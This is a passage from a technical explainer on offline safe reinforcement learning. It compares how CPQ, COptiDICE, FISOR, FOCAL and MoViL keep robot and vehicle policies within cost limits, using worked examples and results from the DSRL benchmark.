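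Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on the same three robots as BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The cost was again joint torque, which a real robot might limit to prolong the life of its motors, and the limit on the total discounted cost was 30. Each log contained 2 million samples. The safe half came from a low-reward policy trained online to respect that limit, and the unsafe half from a high-reward policy trained without the limit. CPQ then trained for 500,000 steps, with regular evaluations of 10 episodes each.

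CPQ kept its cost within the limit on all three robots and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Another baseline, CBPL, diverged on all three, which the paper attributes to large errors in estimating the value of unfamiliar actions.

CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. Xu and colleagues explain that the autoencoder sometimes mistakes familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, and step 1 then makes their estimated cost far too high. They suggest detecting unfamiliar actions more accurately. Raising the threshold d would also reduce these false flags, but it would miss more unfamiliar actions. The distorted critic can also cause problems later. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) lists erroneous value estimates among the obstacles to improving an offline-trained safe policy through further online training.

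The test was favourable to CPQ in two ways. Torque depends directly on the action, so every log entry records the cost of what the robot just did, and there are no rare costly events, such as collisions, that might be missing from the log. Half of the data also came from a policy that already met the same limit. The test used the same simulator that produced the log, so the results cover new actions in unchanged conditions.

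### COptiDICE: estimating where the policy will go

An actor-critic method with a Lagrange multiplier has to adjust the critics, the policy and the multiplier together, and Lee and colleagues argue that this can be very unstable. COptiDICE works instead with the policy's **stationary distribution**, the discounted shares of visits d_π from the previous section. If P_t(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, then:

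$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 P_2(s,a)+\dots\right]$$

The policy's average cost per step is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its cost. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 5 on the discounted total is the same as a limit of 0.05 on this average.

An offline learner cannot observe d_π, but it can rewrite the average in terms of the log's distribution d_D:

$$\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d_D(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,c(s,a),\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}$$

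The right-hand side is an average over the lines of the log, with each cost multiplied by the **correction ratio** w. The largest value of this ratio is the coverage coefficient M from the previous section.

For the robot that takes the corridor on 60 per cent of its trips, w is 0.6/0.02 = 30 for the corridor and 0.4/0.98 = 0.41 for the main hall. If one of the five logged corridor trips had ended in a collision, the log would have shown the corridor's true average cost of 11, and the weighted average would have been 0.02 × 30 × 11 + 0.98 × 0.41 × 1 = 7, the policy's true cost. The combined approach that Xu and colleagues criticize weights each state's predicted cost by how often the state occurs in the log, while COptiDICE weights it by how often the new policy would visit the state.

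### The regularized objective

COptiDICE searches for the distribution d with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the log:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\beta\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

Here D_f measures how much the two distributions differ, and β (written α in the paper) sets the strength of the penalty. One constraint requires the average cost per step to be within the limit. Another requires the visits to be possible in the environment:

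$$\sum_{a}d(x,a)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(x\,|\,s,a)\,d(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,p_0(x)$$

This equation must hold for every state x, where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and T is the transition function. The visits to a state must equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states, with discounting. Without this condition, the learner could assign the car many visits to its destination and none to the roads that lead there.

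In their small test problems, Lee and colleagues measured the difference as D_f, the average of ½(w − 1)² over the log. Because of the square, large departures raise D_f disproportionately. D_f is 0.01 for a robot that raises its use of the corridor from 2 to 4 per cent of trips, and 8.6 for one that raises it from 2 to 60 per cent.

The learner does not know T, so Lee and colleagues attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint and rearrange the problem until every term is an average over the log. Let λ be the multiplier for cost and v(s) the one for visits to state s. For each state and action, define:

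$$e(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]-v(s)$$

This is the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than what v(s) leads one to expect, after a deduction for cost. With the squared measure above, the best ratio has a simple formula:

$$w(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{e(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β at 0.5, an advantage of 0.5 doubles an action's share of visits, an advantage of −0.25 halves it, and an advantage of −0.5 or less removes the action altogether. The only remaining unknowns are λ and v, which can be found through a single convex minimization, a problem with no misleading local optima. The minimization is no longer convex when Lee and colleagues replace the table of values for v with a neural network to handle larger tasks. For those tasks, the learner also replaces the average over possible next states with the single next state recorded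 in the log, so the objective is exact only if the environment has no randomness.

Some later methods changed the training rule for v to earn more reward, but this made the cost estimate less accurate. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), a group that includes COptiDICE's first author, study this problem in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the ratio from one such rule corrects only the probability of each action within a state. The estimate therefore still weights states by how often they appear in the log. When they used such ratios to predict the total reward of policies on three simulated robots, the typical errors were 91, 88 and 112. After they restored the missing correction for states, the errors fell to 21, 26 and 9. When a cost estimate has the same fault, the method adjusts the multiplier using the wrong cost, and Kim and colleagues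 report that the uncorrected method completely fails to satisfy the cost constraint.

### The upper bound on cost

Even a correct ratio yields only an estimate, because the log is finite. In a first version of COptiDICE, the multiplier λ rises whenever the plain estimate, the log's average of w × c, exceeds the limit. Lee and colleagues call this version naive, and its policies often exceeded the limit in use. The final version replaces the plain estimate with the highest value it could take if the frequencies of the logged samples were slightly different:

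$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d_D)\le\varepsilon$$

Here p̃ is a reweighted version of the log, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A version of the condition on visits also applies. The solution gives more weight to samples that have a high cost or lead to high-cost states. The resulting cost estimate equals the plain estimate at ε = 0 and rises with ε.

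The earlier log has one collision in every five corridor trips. For small problems, Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1 divided by the number of logged trajectories, which is 0.0004 for 250 trips. If collisions and safe passages count as different kinds of sample, the worst reweighting allowed at this ε raises the corridor's collision rate from 20 to about 28 per cent, and the policy's estimated cost from 7 to about 9.5. When the plain estimate is just under the limit, an increase this large forces the learner to choose a more cautious policy.

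In the original log, however, none of the five corridor trips included a collision. Every sample therefore has a cost of 1, so reweighting can't change the average, and the upper bound is 1 for any ε. The bound accounts for logged events being over- or underrepresented by chance, but not for events missing from the log.

Lee and colleagues adapted the bound from an earlier method, CoinDICE. In CoinDICE, ε can be set to give a chosen level of confidence as the log grows. The proof of this applies when the ratios and the worst reweighting are estimated together, but COptiDICE holds the ratios fixed to save computation and treats ε as a setting to choose. COptiDICE's two propositions show that its optimization problems have simpler equivalent forms, but they don't prove that the trained policy meets the limit.

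Training on large tasks also weakens the bound slightly. COptiDICE minimizes a formula containing the logarithm of an average over all the logged data, which the program approximates with batches of 1,024 samples. The logarithm of a small batch's average tends to be too low, making the computed bound too low as well, which is the unsafe direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a bias and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

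### From ratios to a policy

The ratios describe how often the best policy would visit each logged state and action, but a car needs a rule for choosing actions. COptiDICE obtains one by weighted imitation:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[w(s,a)\,\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

The policy learns to copy the actions in the log, but a line with a ratio of 2 counts twice as much as a line with a ratio of 1, and a line with a ratio of 0 doesn't count. Training therefore never pushes the policy towards an action that the drivers didn't take.

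Kim and colleagues point out that some measures of difference give a ratio of 0 to every action in some logged states, so the imitation step doesn't train the policy in those states. They treat this as wasted data, but it also matters for safety, because a disturbance could push the car into a state where the policy has had no training, even though the log shows what drivers did there. For their larger tasks, Lee and colleagues used a measure that keeps the ratios above 0, though they can be tiny.

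### COptiDICE with and without the upper bound

Lee and colleagues first ran 10,000 trials on randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions. The limit was an average cost of 0.1 per step. One action always had zero cost, so a policy within the limit always existed. The behaviour policy had an average cost of either 0.09, just within the limit, or 0.11, just above it. Each log contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

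When the behaviour policy complied with the cost limit, a baseline that fitted a model to the log and then solved it severely exceeded the limit on small logs. The naive version of COptiDICE did better, as did C-SPIBB, another method that discourages departures from the log. The final version of COptiDICE controlled costs much more strictly than either and still earned more reward than C-SPIBB.

The upper bound mattered most with the behaviour policy that exceeded the limit. The naive version and all the other methods then had severe violations, because they stayed close to logged behaviour that was already over the limit. Only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit, though meeting it reduced the reward somewhat on very small logs.

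Three variations of the experiment gave similar results:

- Mixing data from the two behaviour policies in proportions of 80 to 20, in either direction, left the ranking of the methods unchanged.
- With limits from 0.08 to 0.12, and with new training for each, the final version stayed robust while the others failed mainly at the low limits.
- When the behaviour policy used only two or three of the four actions, the final version kept its advantage, although two actions left less room to improve on the log than three.

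These results are averages over the 10,000 trials, so we can't tell from an average cost below 0.1 how many individual policies exceeded the limit. The behaviour policies were so close to the limit that a small change in cost could put a policy above or below it.

The second set of experiments used four simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL suite. Each step that broke a safety condition had a cost of 1. The limit was 0.1 for the cartpole and walker and 0.3 for the quadruped and humanoid, so a compliant policy could break the condition on up to 10 or 30 per cent of its steps. The logs contained 1,000 episodes for the first two tasks and 5,000 for the others. In the main comparison, 80 per cent of the episodes met the limit, and Lee and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

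Plain imitation generally stayed within the limit but earned little reward. The naive version of COptiDICE frequently exceeded the limit. The final version violated it less than the other methods and earned significantly more reward than imitation. Lee and colleagues then reduced the share of compliant episodes in the walker's log to 50 and 20 per cent. Rewards and costs rose for every method, and the naive version had severe violations when most of the log was unsafe. The upper bound again made the policy more robust, and larger values of ε made it more cautious.

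Results from an independent test are less encouraging. *Offline Algorithms*, a benchmark page from OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, gives average episode costs for two tasks in which a simulated robot drives in circles with a cost limit of 25.

| β, which rises with the share of safe episodes in the log | Point robot, imitation | Point robot, COptiDICE | Car robot, imitation | Car robot, COptiDICE |
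|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 110 | 67 | 151 | 91 |
| 0.50 | 62 | 54 | 126 | 71 |
| 0.75 | 41 | 70 | 86 | 49 |

COptiDICE had the lowest cost of the four methods tested in four of the six cases, but its cost was 2.0 to 3.6 times the limit in all six. With the point robot, its cost was higher when it was trained on the safest log than on either of the other two. The tests used OmniSafe's own implementation, whose settings may have been less suitable than those of Lee and colleagues. But the results agree with those Kim and colleagues reported on the DSRL benchmark, where COptiDICE's average normalized cost was above 1 in all three groups of tasks. An upper bound on estimated cost evidently does not ensure that the true cost stays below the limit.

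### Coverage and the remaining kinds of shift

The derivation of COptiDICE assumes that the log contains every state and action. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that the method also runs without this assumption, but it then solves a reduced problem in which the policy can only visit logged states and take logged actions. In a real car, the policy network only approximates the logged actions, and a slightly different turn of the wheel may lead to a state that no driver in the log reached. Neither the cost estimate nor its upper bound includes the costs incurred there.

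CPQ does not have to match the mixture of behaviour in the log, so it depends less on the log in that respect. But it checks for unfamiliar actions only in familiar states, and its autoencoder can't reliably judge an action in a state unlike any in its training data. By contrast, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that lowers the value of anything outside its expert demonstrations and a store of online experience, but this requires collecting new data, which an offline learner can't do.

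Both methods apply their safeguards only during training. Neither CPQ's cost critic nor COptiDICE's upper bound checks the finished policy's actions, so the policy still acts in states its training did not cover, without any warning.

Changing the cost limit requires retraining, because CPQ's filter and COptiDICE's multiplier both depend on the limit. Retraining can use the same log. Xu and colleagues report that CPQ is robust to different limits.

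Both methods also use the logged next states to predict what will happen in deployment. COptiDICE's upper bound allows for logged outcomes occurring at slightly different frequencies, so in principle it could cover a small change in the environment, such as people pushing trolleys out into a corridor a little more often. Lee and colleagues did not design or test it for that purpose. If a frozen road makes the car slide in a way that the log never recorded, COptiDICE cannot account for the slide by reweighting the log, and CPQ still treats normal braking in a familiar state as a familiar action.

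## How do reachability-based methods decide which states are safe?

Reachability-based methods estimate whether there is any way to avoid every future violation from a given state. The states where this is possible form the **feasible region**. The policy can pursue reward inside this region, but outside it can only limit the violations. CPQ and COptiDICE instead add up costs over time and compare the total with a limit.

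### The worst violation on the best path

The idea comes from control theory, under the name **Hamilton-Jacobi reachability**. It starts with a function h(s) that is positive if state s violates the safety condition and zero or negative if it does not. For the delivery car, h could be 1 minus the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so that coming within a metre counts as a violation. The value of a state is then:

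$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

The maximum gives the worst point on the trajectory under a policy π, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst point is least bad. If the value is zero or below, at least one policy avoids all violations from s onwards, so s is feasible. If it is above zero, every policy eventually leads to a violation.

Suppose a lorry has broken down across a narrow road with barriers on both sides. The car approaches at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 56 metres to stop.

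| Distance to the lorry | h now | Result of braking as hard as possible | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | −69 | Stops 14 m short | −13 |
| 40 m | −39 | Hits the lorry at 16 m/s | 1 |

At 40 metres, the car is still on the road, has not hit anything and has a cost of zero for this step. But it is outside the feasible region because it is going too fast to stop in time.

A perfect cost critic would detect this too, since the lowest total cost the car could still achieve is above zero. However, estimation errors affect the two measures differently. A feasible state has a lowest total cost of exactly zero, which a learned estimate seldom matches. The reachability value of the car at 70 metres is −13, so an estimate that is too high by less than 13 still correctly marks the state as feasible.

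Zheng and colleagues compared the two measures on a small navigation problem with two hazards, using 100,000 logged steps. Even when they counted states with a summed cost of up to 0.001 as feasible, errors in the cost estimate made the infeasible region far too large.

Control engineers usually use known equations of motion to compute the value on a grid of states. A grid for a car described by position and heading may need 331,240 points (91 × 91 × 40). If each state has ten numbers, with 40 grid points for each number, the grid needs about 10¹⁶ points. An offline learner also lacks the equations, so it has to estimate the value from the log.

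### The feasible Bellman operator on a three-state chain

FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, learns a function Q_h(s, a), the worst violation that follows if the policy takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The training target resembles that of a cost critic, with a maximum in place of a sum:

$$\text{target}=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\left\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\right\},\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')$$

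The maximum is there because the worst violation of a trip is either the present one or the worst one still to come.

The DSRL logs record costs but not h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 for every step without a cost and to 25 for every step with one. They found that the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero, as it was with 25, and they could check this average without a simulator. This substitution loses some information, because a car about to hit the lorry gets the same h as a parked one.

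Suppose state A is the car at 70 metres, B is the car at 40 metres and C is the collision. In A the driver can brake, which ends the trip safely, or continue to B. Every action in B leads to C, and the car then stays in C. With γ at 0.99, and with h as the starting estimate everywhere, the updates give:

| | A, brake | A, continue | B, any action | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | −1 | −1 | −1 | 25 |
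| After one update | −1 | −1 | 24.74 | 25 |
| After two updates | −1 | 24.48 | 24.74 | 25 |

The first update for B is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74. The second update propagates the danger back to the decision to continue from A, and further updates change nothing. The value of A is the lower of its two entries, −1, so A is feasible. B is infeasible, even though its own h is −1.

The discount factor γ makes the update a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single value, but this value is the exact worst violation only as γ approaches 1. With Zheng and colleagues' settings, a state n safe steps before an unavoidable violation has the value 26 × 0.99ⁿ − 1, which drops below zero at n = 325. A drone that has too little battery to get home but will not crash for another 400 steps would therefore count as safe. This horizon also depends on the score chosen for violations. In an imitation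 learning experiment, Zheng and colleagues used a score of 1 instead of 25, which shortens the horizon to 69 steps. The longer horizon seems sufficient for a car, which can usually avoid a collision given several hundred steps' notice.

### Finding the safest action without leaving the log

The minimum over a′ in the training target would select unfamiliar actions whose harm the critic underestimates. FISOR instead trains a separate function V_h(s) on logged actions only, by minimizing

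$$\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}[u>0]\right|u^2,\qquad u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$$

With τ at 0.9, errors count nine times as much when V_h is above a logged action's value as when it is below. V_h therefore ends up near the lowest values among the logged actions. Zheng and colleagues call this reversed expectile regression, because the usual version approximates a maximum.

The approximation errs on the side of marking states infeasible. Suppose half of the drivers in state A braked, with a value of −1, and half continued, with a value of 24.48. The average is 11.7 and the true minimum is −1. The regression gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 24.48 = 1.5, so it marks A as infeasible even though braking would have been safe. The value falls to zero or below only if drivers braked on at least 73 per cent of the logged occasions. Raising τ to 0.99 would give −0.75 with the original half-and-half log, but the estimate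 would depend heavily on the few lowest predictions, including any that are mistakenly low. In the navigation problem, lower settings of τ shrank the learned region.

FISOR also trains two versions of Q_h and uses the higher prediction.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same operator and regression for a real version of the car problem. It fits the value to a large log of extreme driving because grid-based solvers need too much computation and nobody can practise emergency manoeuvres by trial and error.

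### Two objectives, one policy

Once it has estimated the region, FISOR gives the policy a different objective on each side of the boundary:

- In a feasible state, the policy maximizes reward, using only actions with Q_h at or below zero.
- In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and minimizes the worst violation still to come.

Both objectives come with a limit on how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy. The best policy then gives each action its probability under the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight.

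$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\left(3A_r(s,a)\right)\,\mathbf{1}\left[Q_h(s,a)\le 0\right] & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0\\[4pt] \exp\left(-5A_h(s,a)\right) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

A_r is the action's reward advantage, and A_h is Q_h minus V_h. In a feasible state, an action with a reward advantage of 0.5 has a weight of 4.5, one with a reward advantage of −0.5 has a weight of 0.2, and one that fails the safety check has a weight of 0. In an infeasible state, an action whose predicted worst violation is 0.4 below the state's value has a weight of 7.4.

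FISOR uses no Lagrange multiplier or cost limit. It can train its feasibility and reward estimates separately, and neither depends on the policy it is currently training. Unlike CPQ's filter, FISOR's second objective still ranks the actions when all of them fail the safety check.

The separation can lower reward. FISOR trains its reward critic on all logged steps, including unsafe ones, so the critic may assign a high value to a safe turning because it leads to a road where drivers gained time by overtaking dangerously. The policy would take the turning and then have to drive slowly because it avoids dangerous overtaking. CPQ avoids this problem by removing rejected actions from its reward target.

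FISOR turns the weights into a policy by training a **diffusion model** with weighted imitation. Training adds random noise to each logged action in five steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the state. An error on an action with a weight of 4.5 counts 4.5 times as much as the same error on an action with a weight of 1. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the generated actions follow the weighted distribution exactly.

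Diffusion models can represent several separate clusters of actions. Suppose half the drivers passed a parked van on the left and half on the right. A policy that models the steering angle as a single bell curve may put the peak between the two groups and drive into the van.

When deployed, FISOR samples 16 actions from the diffusion model and executes the one with the lowest Q_h, a check that CPQ and COptiDICE lack. The check is least reliable for dangerous actions whose Q_h the critic underestimates. On one task, in which a car-like robot pushes an object, Zheng and colleagues found that sampling more candidates made the policy more conservative but had little effect on whether it met the limit.

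### FISOR without reachability and without diffusion

Zheng and colleagues tested how much reachability contributes by estimating the safe region from a summed cost instead. They ran this version on eight tasks in which simulated robots run or circle within boundaries.

| Task | Reward, summed cost | Reward, FISOR | Normalized cost, summed cost | Normalized cost, FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
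| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | 5.12 | 0.55 |

Reward was lower than FISOR's on all eight tasks, averaging −0.03 against 0.39. CarRun is a clear case of degenerate safety. Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to an overly large infeasible region, in which the policy does not optimize for reward. That explanation fits CarRun but not DroneRun or CarCircle, where cost also rose far above the limit.

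Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy raised the cost on all six navigation tasks tested, and the cost exceeded the limit on five of them. On CarPush2, normalized cost rose from 0.89 to 4.45. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the simpler policy fits the logged actions poorly inside and outside the feasible region. Removing the objective for infeasible states also raised the cost on all six tasks.

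Reachability did not work well offline without the other parts of FISOR. Zheng and colleagues took an online method that enforces reachability with a Lagrange multiplier and added a term to keep its policy close to the logged data. On the eight running and circling tasks, this method had an average normalized cost of 17.1 and an average reward of −0.08. Its multiplier, critics and policy all depended on one another during training, which FISOR was designed to avoid.

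### FOCAL: critic gradients and narrower sampling

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, estimates the region almost exactly as FISOR does, but trains the policy differently. Keswani and colleagues object that FISOR's exponential weights magnify the critic's errors. If the critic overestimates an action's reward advantage by 1, the weight is 20 times too large, and a few such actions can dominate training. They prove that the variance of the resulting updates grows exponentially with the size of the error, whereas in FOCAL the variance is bounded by a quantity proportional to the variance of the critic's errors. The proof covers weights without a maximum, but FISOR caps its weights at 100 and 150. This limits the effect of errors but gives all actions above the cap the same weight.

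FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model that CPQ uses to detect unfamiliar actions. For each logged action a, it produces a reconstruction â, and training minimizes one of two expressions:

$$\text{feasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\qquad\qquad \text{infeasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a)$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction near the logged action. The second moves it toward higher estimated reward or lower estimated harm. If λ_r is 0.1 and estimated reward rises by 2 per unit of steering, the target for the reconstruction is 0.1 units from the driver's action. Training skips actions that the critic marks as unsafe in feasible states, and steps where the two safety estimates contradict each other.

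FISOR's weights apply only to actions that the drivers took, while FOCAL relies on the critics' slopes around those actions. The expression for feasible states does not contain Q_h, so only closeness to a safe logged action keeps a new action safe. Keswani and colleagues bound how much harm the critic can predict at the training target, but the bound is above zero, so the target may lie slightly outside the estimated region.

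FOCAL also changes how it samples actions in use. It draws a random code, decodes it into an action, and scales the spread of the codes by the state's value:

$$\sigma(s)=-V_h(s),\ \text{kept between } 0.1 \text{ and } 1$$

A state with a value of −1 gets the full spread. The spread is 0.4 at a value of −0.4, and 0.1 at all values from −0.1 upwards, which include those of every infeasible state. The policy therefore generates mostly typical actions near the estimated boundary. FOCAL keeps those of the 16 candidates with Q_h at or below zero and executes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h.

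In an ablation, the adaptive spread kept the cost within the limit on all four tasks. On the CarGoal1 navigation task, the normalized cost was 0.80 with the adaptive spread, and 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43 with fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. On DroneRun, it was 0.58 with the adaptive spread, and 0.80, 1.26 and 1.33 with the same fixed spreads. Sampling narrowly in every state was not safer, perhaps because it gives the filter fewer distinct actions to choose from.

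FOCAL is also faster because the autoencoder produces an action in a single pass. Simulating 1,000 steps of a walking robot took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL, compared with about 18 with FISOR.

### MoViL: removing unsafe states round by round

MoViL, from *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the estimated worst violation with a yes-or-no label. It begins with the set K₀ of all states that are not themselves violations. Each round keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state still in the set:

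$$K_{k+1}=\{s\in K_k:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k\}$$

In the three-state chain, K₀ contains A and B. The first round removes B because all its actions lead to the collision, and keeps A because the driver can brake there. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for at least k more steps. The set never grows, and under mild conditions it converges to the true feasible region.

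The labels are always 0 or 1, so distant violations don't lose weight as they do under discounting. But the number of rounds also limits the horizon. In the benchmark experiments, training stopped after 20 to 100 rounds, once the share of remaining states had stabilized. Even with perfect labels, 100 rounds can guarantee only 100 safe steps, a shorter horizon than FISOR's 325.

MoViL uses a log to estimate the probability that logged behaviour in a state leads safely into the previous set, and keeps the state if that probability is at least 10 per cent. With accurate estimates, it would keep state A even if only one driver in ten had braked there, whereas FISOR's regression would need 73 per cent of drivers to have braked. MoViL also protects any state followed by k safe steps in the log, because a state removed by mistake can never return and may cause others to be removed.

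MoViL trains its policy only by imitating the best low-cost episodes. At each step, two networks estimate the probability that the policy's proposed action leads safely into the learned set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, MoViL executes the action. Otherwise, it compares ten candidates (the original action and nine variations on it) and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. That action does not have to meet the 0.99 threshold, so MoViL can execute an action that the networks classify as unsafe.

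### How accurate is the learned region?

The MoViL paper does compare the learned region with an independent reference. The test uses a Dubins car, a simple model that moves at constant speed and can only steer, near a round obstacle. The reference is a numerical solution on the grid of 331,240 points mentioned above. Over three training runs, each checked on 60,000 states, the average errors were:

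| Method | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FVI, which uses the known equations of motion | 0.21% | 0.91% |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% |

FISOR made no dangerous errors but rejected many safe states. According to the paper, this is because a value of zero does not correspond exactly to the true boundary. The expectile regression probably also contributes. The steering in this log was random, so in states near the obstacle, only some of the logged actions would have avoided it, and the regression marks those states as infeasible.

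The test conditions were favourable because the car's state has only three variables, its motion is deterministic, and the log contains 200,000 steps, many from trips that started near the obstacle. The evaluation states were a fixed sample, half of them concentrated around the obstacle, so a policy that seeks reward along the boundary could reach mislabelled states more often than the percentages suggest.

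Results are worse on harder tasks. For each action FOCAL executed, Keswani and colleagues recorded whether the critic had classified it as safe and whether a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode.

| Task | Approved, among steps with a violation then or later | Rejected, among steps with no violation then or later |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
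| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |

On two other tasks no violations occurred, so the rate of dangerous errors couldn't be measured. The percentages describe how far one can trust the critic's approval in practice. On AntCircle, about one approved step in ten came at or before a violation. They don't compare the learned region with the true one, because if the critic correctly approves an action and the policy makes a mistake ten steps later, the earlier step still counts as an error.

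### How hard is the constraint?

If the values are exact and there is no randomness, a policy that takes only actions with Q_h at or below zero is guaranteed to stay in the feasible region, because each such action leads to another feasible state. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which applies the same mechanism to online learning, says that the learned version "is not by itself an oracle safety guarantee". FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL learn the values from a finite log, so their hard constraint applies to an estimate.

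Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that FISOR does not always reach zero violations. Its average cost was above zero on 19 of their 26 benchmark tasks, though always within the benchmark's limit. They give two likely reasons. First, training enforces the constraint only in logged states, and extending it to the states that the policy visits requires a bound on the ratio of visits, which is the coverage assumption from the theory of cost critics. Second, the learned values are only close to optimal, even within the data. Keswani and colleagues likewise write that filtering the candidates "reduces, but does not eliminate, constraint violations", and that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states during deployment.

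Randomness weakens FISOR's constraint even when its value estimates are accurate, because the critic averages over the outcomes in the log. If an action leads to a collision with probability p and otherwise to complete safety, its value is about 25.7p − 1, which is below zero for any p under 3.9 per cent. FISOR would therefore treat an action that causes a collision one time in thirty as safe. If violations scored 1 instead of 25, the threshold would be about 50 per cent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints may be difficult for FISOR.

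FISOR and MoViL can treat a random hazard very differently, as the hospital robot's corridor shows. Suppose the log correctly records a collision on one corridor trip in five, a few steps after the robot enters. FISOR gives the state just before the collision a value of about 4, well above zero, and carries that value back to the entrance, so the robot stays out. MoViL keeps the same state in its safe set, because 80 per cent of the logged continuations are safe and MoViL requires only 10 per cent. Entering the corridor then looks certain to lead to a safe state, so it passes the 0.99 test. The robot's actions fail that test only once the robot is next to the side door. MoViL's proof that its learned set contains only safe states assumes an environment without randomness, so it doesn't cover this case. If all five logged trips had passed without a collision, both methods would have accepted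 the corridor.

A change in the environment moves the boundary of the feasible region. If ice reduces the car's braking from 8 to 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at 30 metres per second rises from 56 to 225 metres. The car 70 metres from the lorry is now outside the feasible region, but a critic trained on the old log still gives it a value of −1.

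## How often do these policies exceed the limit on the standard benchmark?

In the results published with the DSRL benchmark, 157 of 266 combinations of method and task (59 per cent) exceed the cost limit. FISOR and FOCAL, which estimate the feasible region, meet the limit on every task that their developers report. But those results cover only some of the benchmark's tasks, and each is an average over three training runs, which can meet the limit even if one of the runs exceeds it.

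### The tasks, the logs and the test

DSRL contains 38 tasks in three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | What the policy controls | What has a cost | Logged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation and circling | 16 | A point-like or car-like robot | Entering hazards or leaving the permitted area | 40,310 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | A running, hopping, walking or swimming robot | Exceeding a speed limit | 11,399 |
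| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or four-legged robot that runs or circles | Leaving the permitted area or, when running, moving too fast | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car on roads of three difficulty levels, in three densities of traffic | Hitting another vehicle or leaving the road | 9,000 |

Liu and colleagues created the logs by training policies online with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained the policies for each task under a range of cost limits, so some policies incurred much higher costs than others. They then pooled the episodes, plotted each one by its total reward and total cost, and used a filter to remove most of the episodes in areas where many fell close together.

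This procedure gives an offline learner unusually varied data. A delivery firm's log would consist mostly of ordinary trips, with a few very cautious or very dangerous ones. A DSRL log spreads its episodes much more evenly between the two extremes. (The main results use these full logs, without the filters that Liu and colleagues also supply.)

Each method was trained with three cost limits and three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the neural networks' starting weights, so each seed gives a separate training run. A method that needs retraining for every limit requires 342 policies for the 38 tasks. Each policy ran for 20 episodes, and each score in the main table is an average over 180 episodes (3 limits × 3 seeds × 20).

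All the test episodes run in the simulator that produced the log, so these scores, like every other result in this section, measure only the distribution shift that a policy causes by acting differently from the logged policies.

### Seven methods on 38 tasks

Besides CPQ, COptiDICE, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, Liu and colleagues tested BC-All, which imitates every episode in the log, and BC-Safe, which imitates only the episodes that stayed within the cost limit. The seventh method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), is a sequence model that predicts the actions that would achieve a given target reward and target cost.

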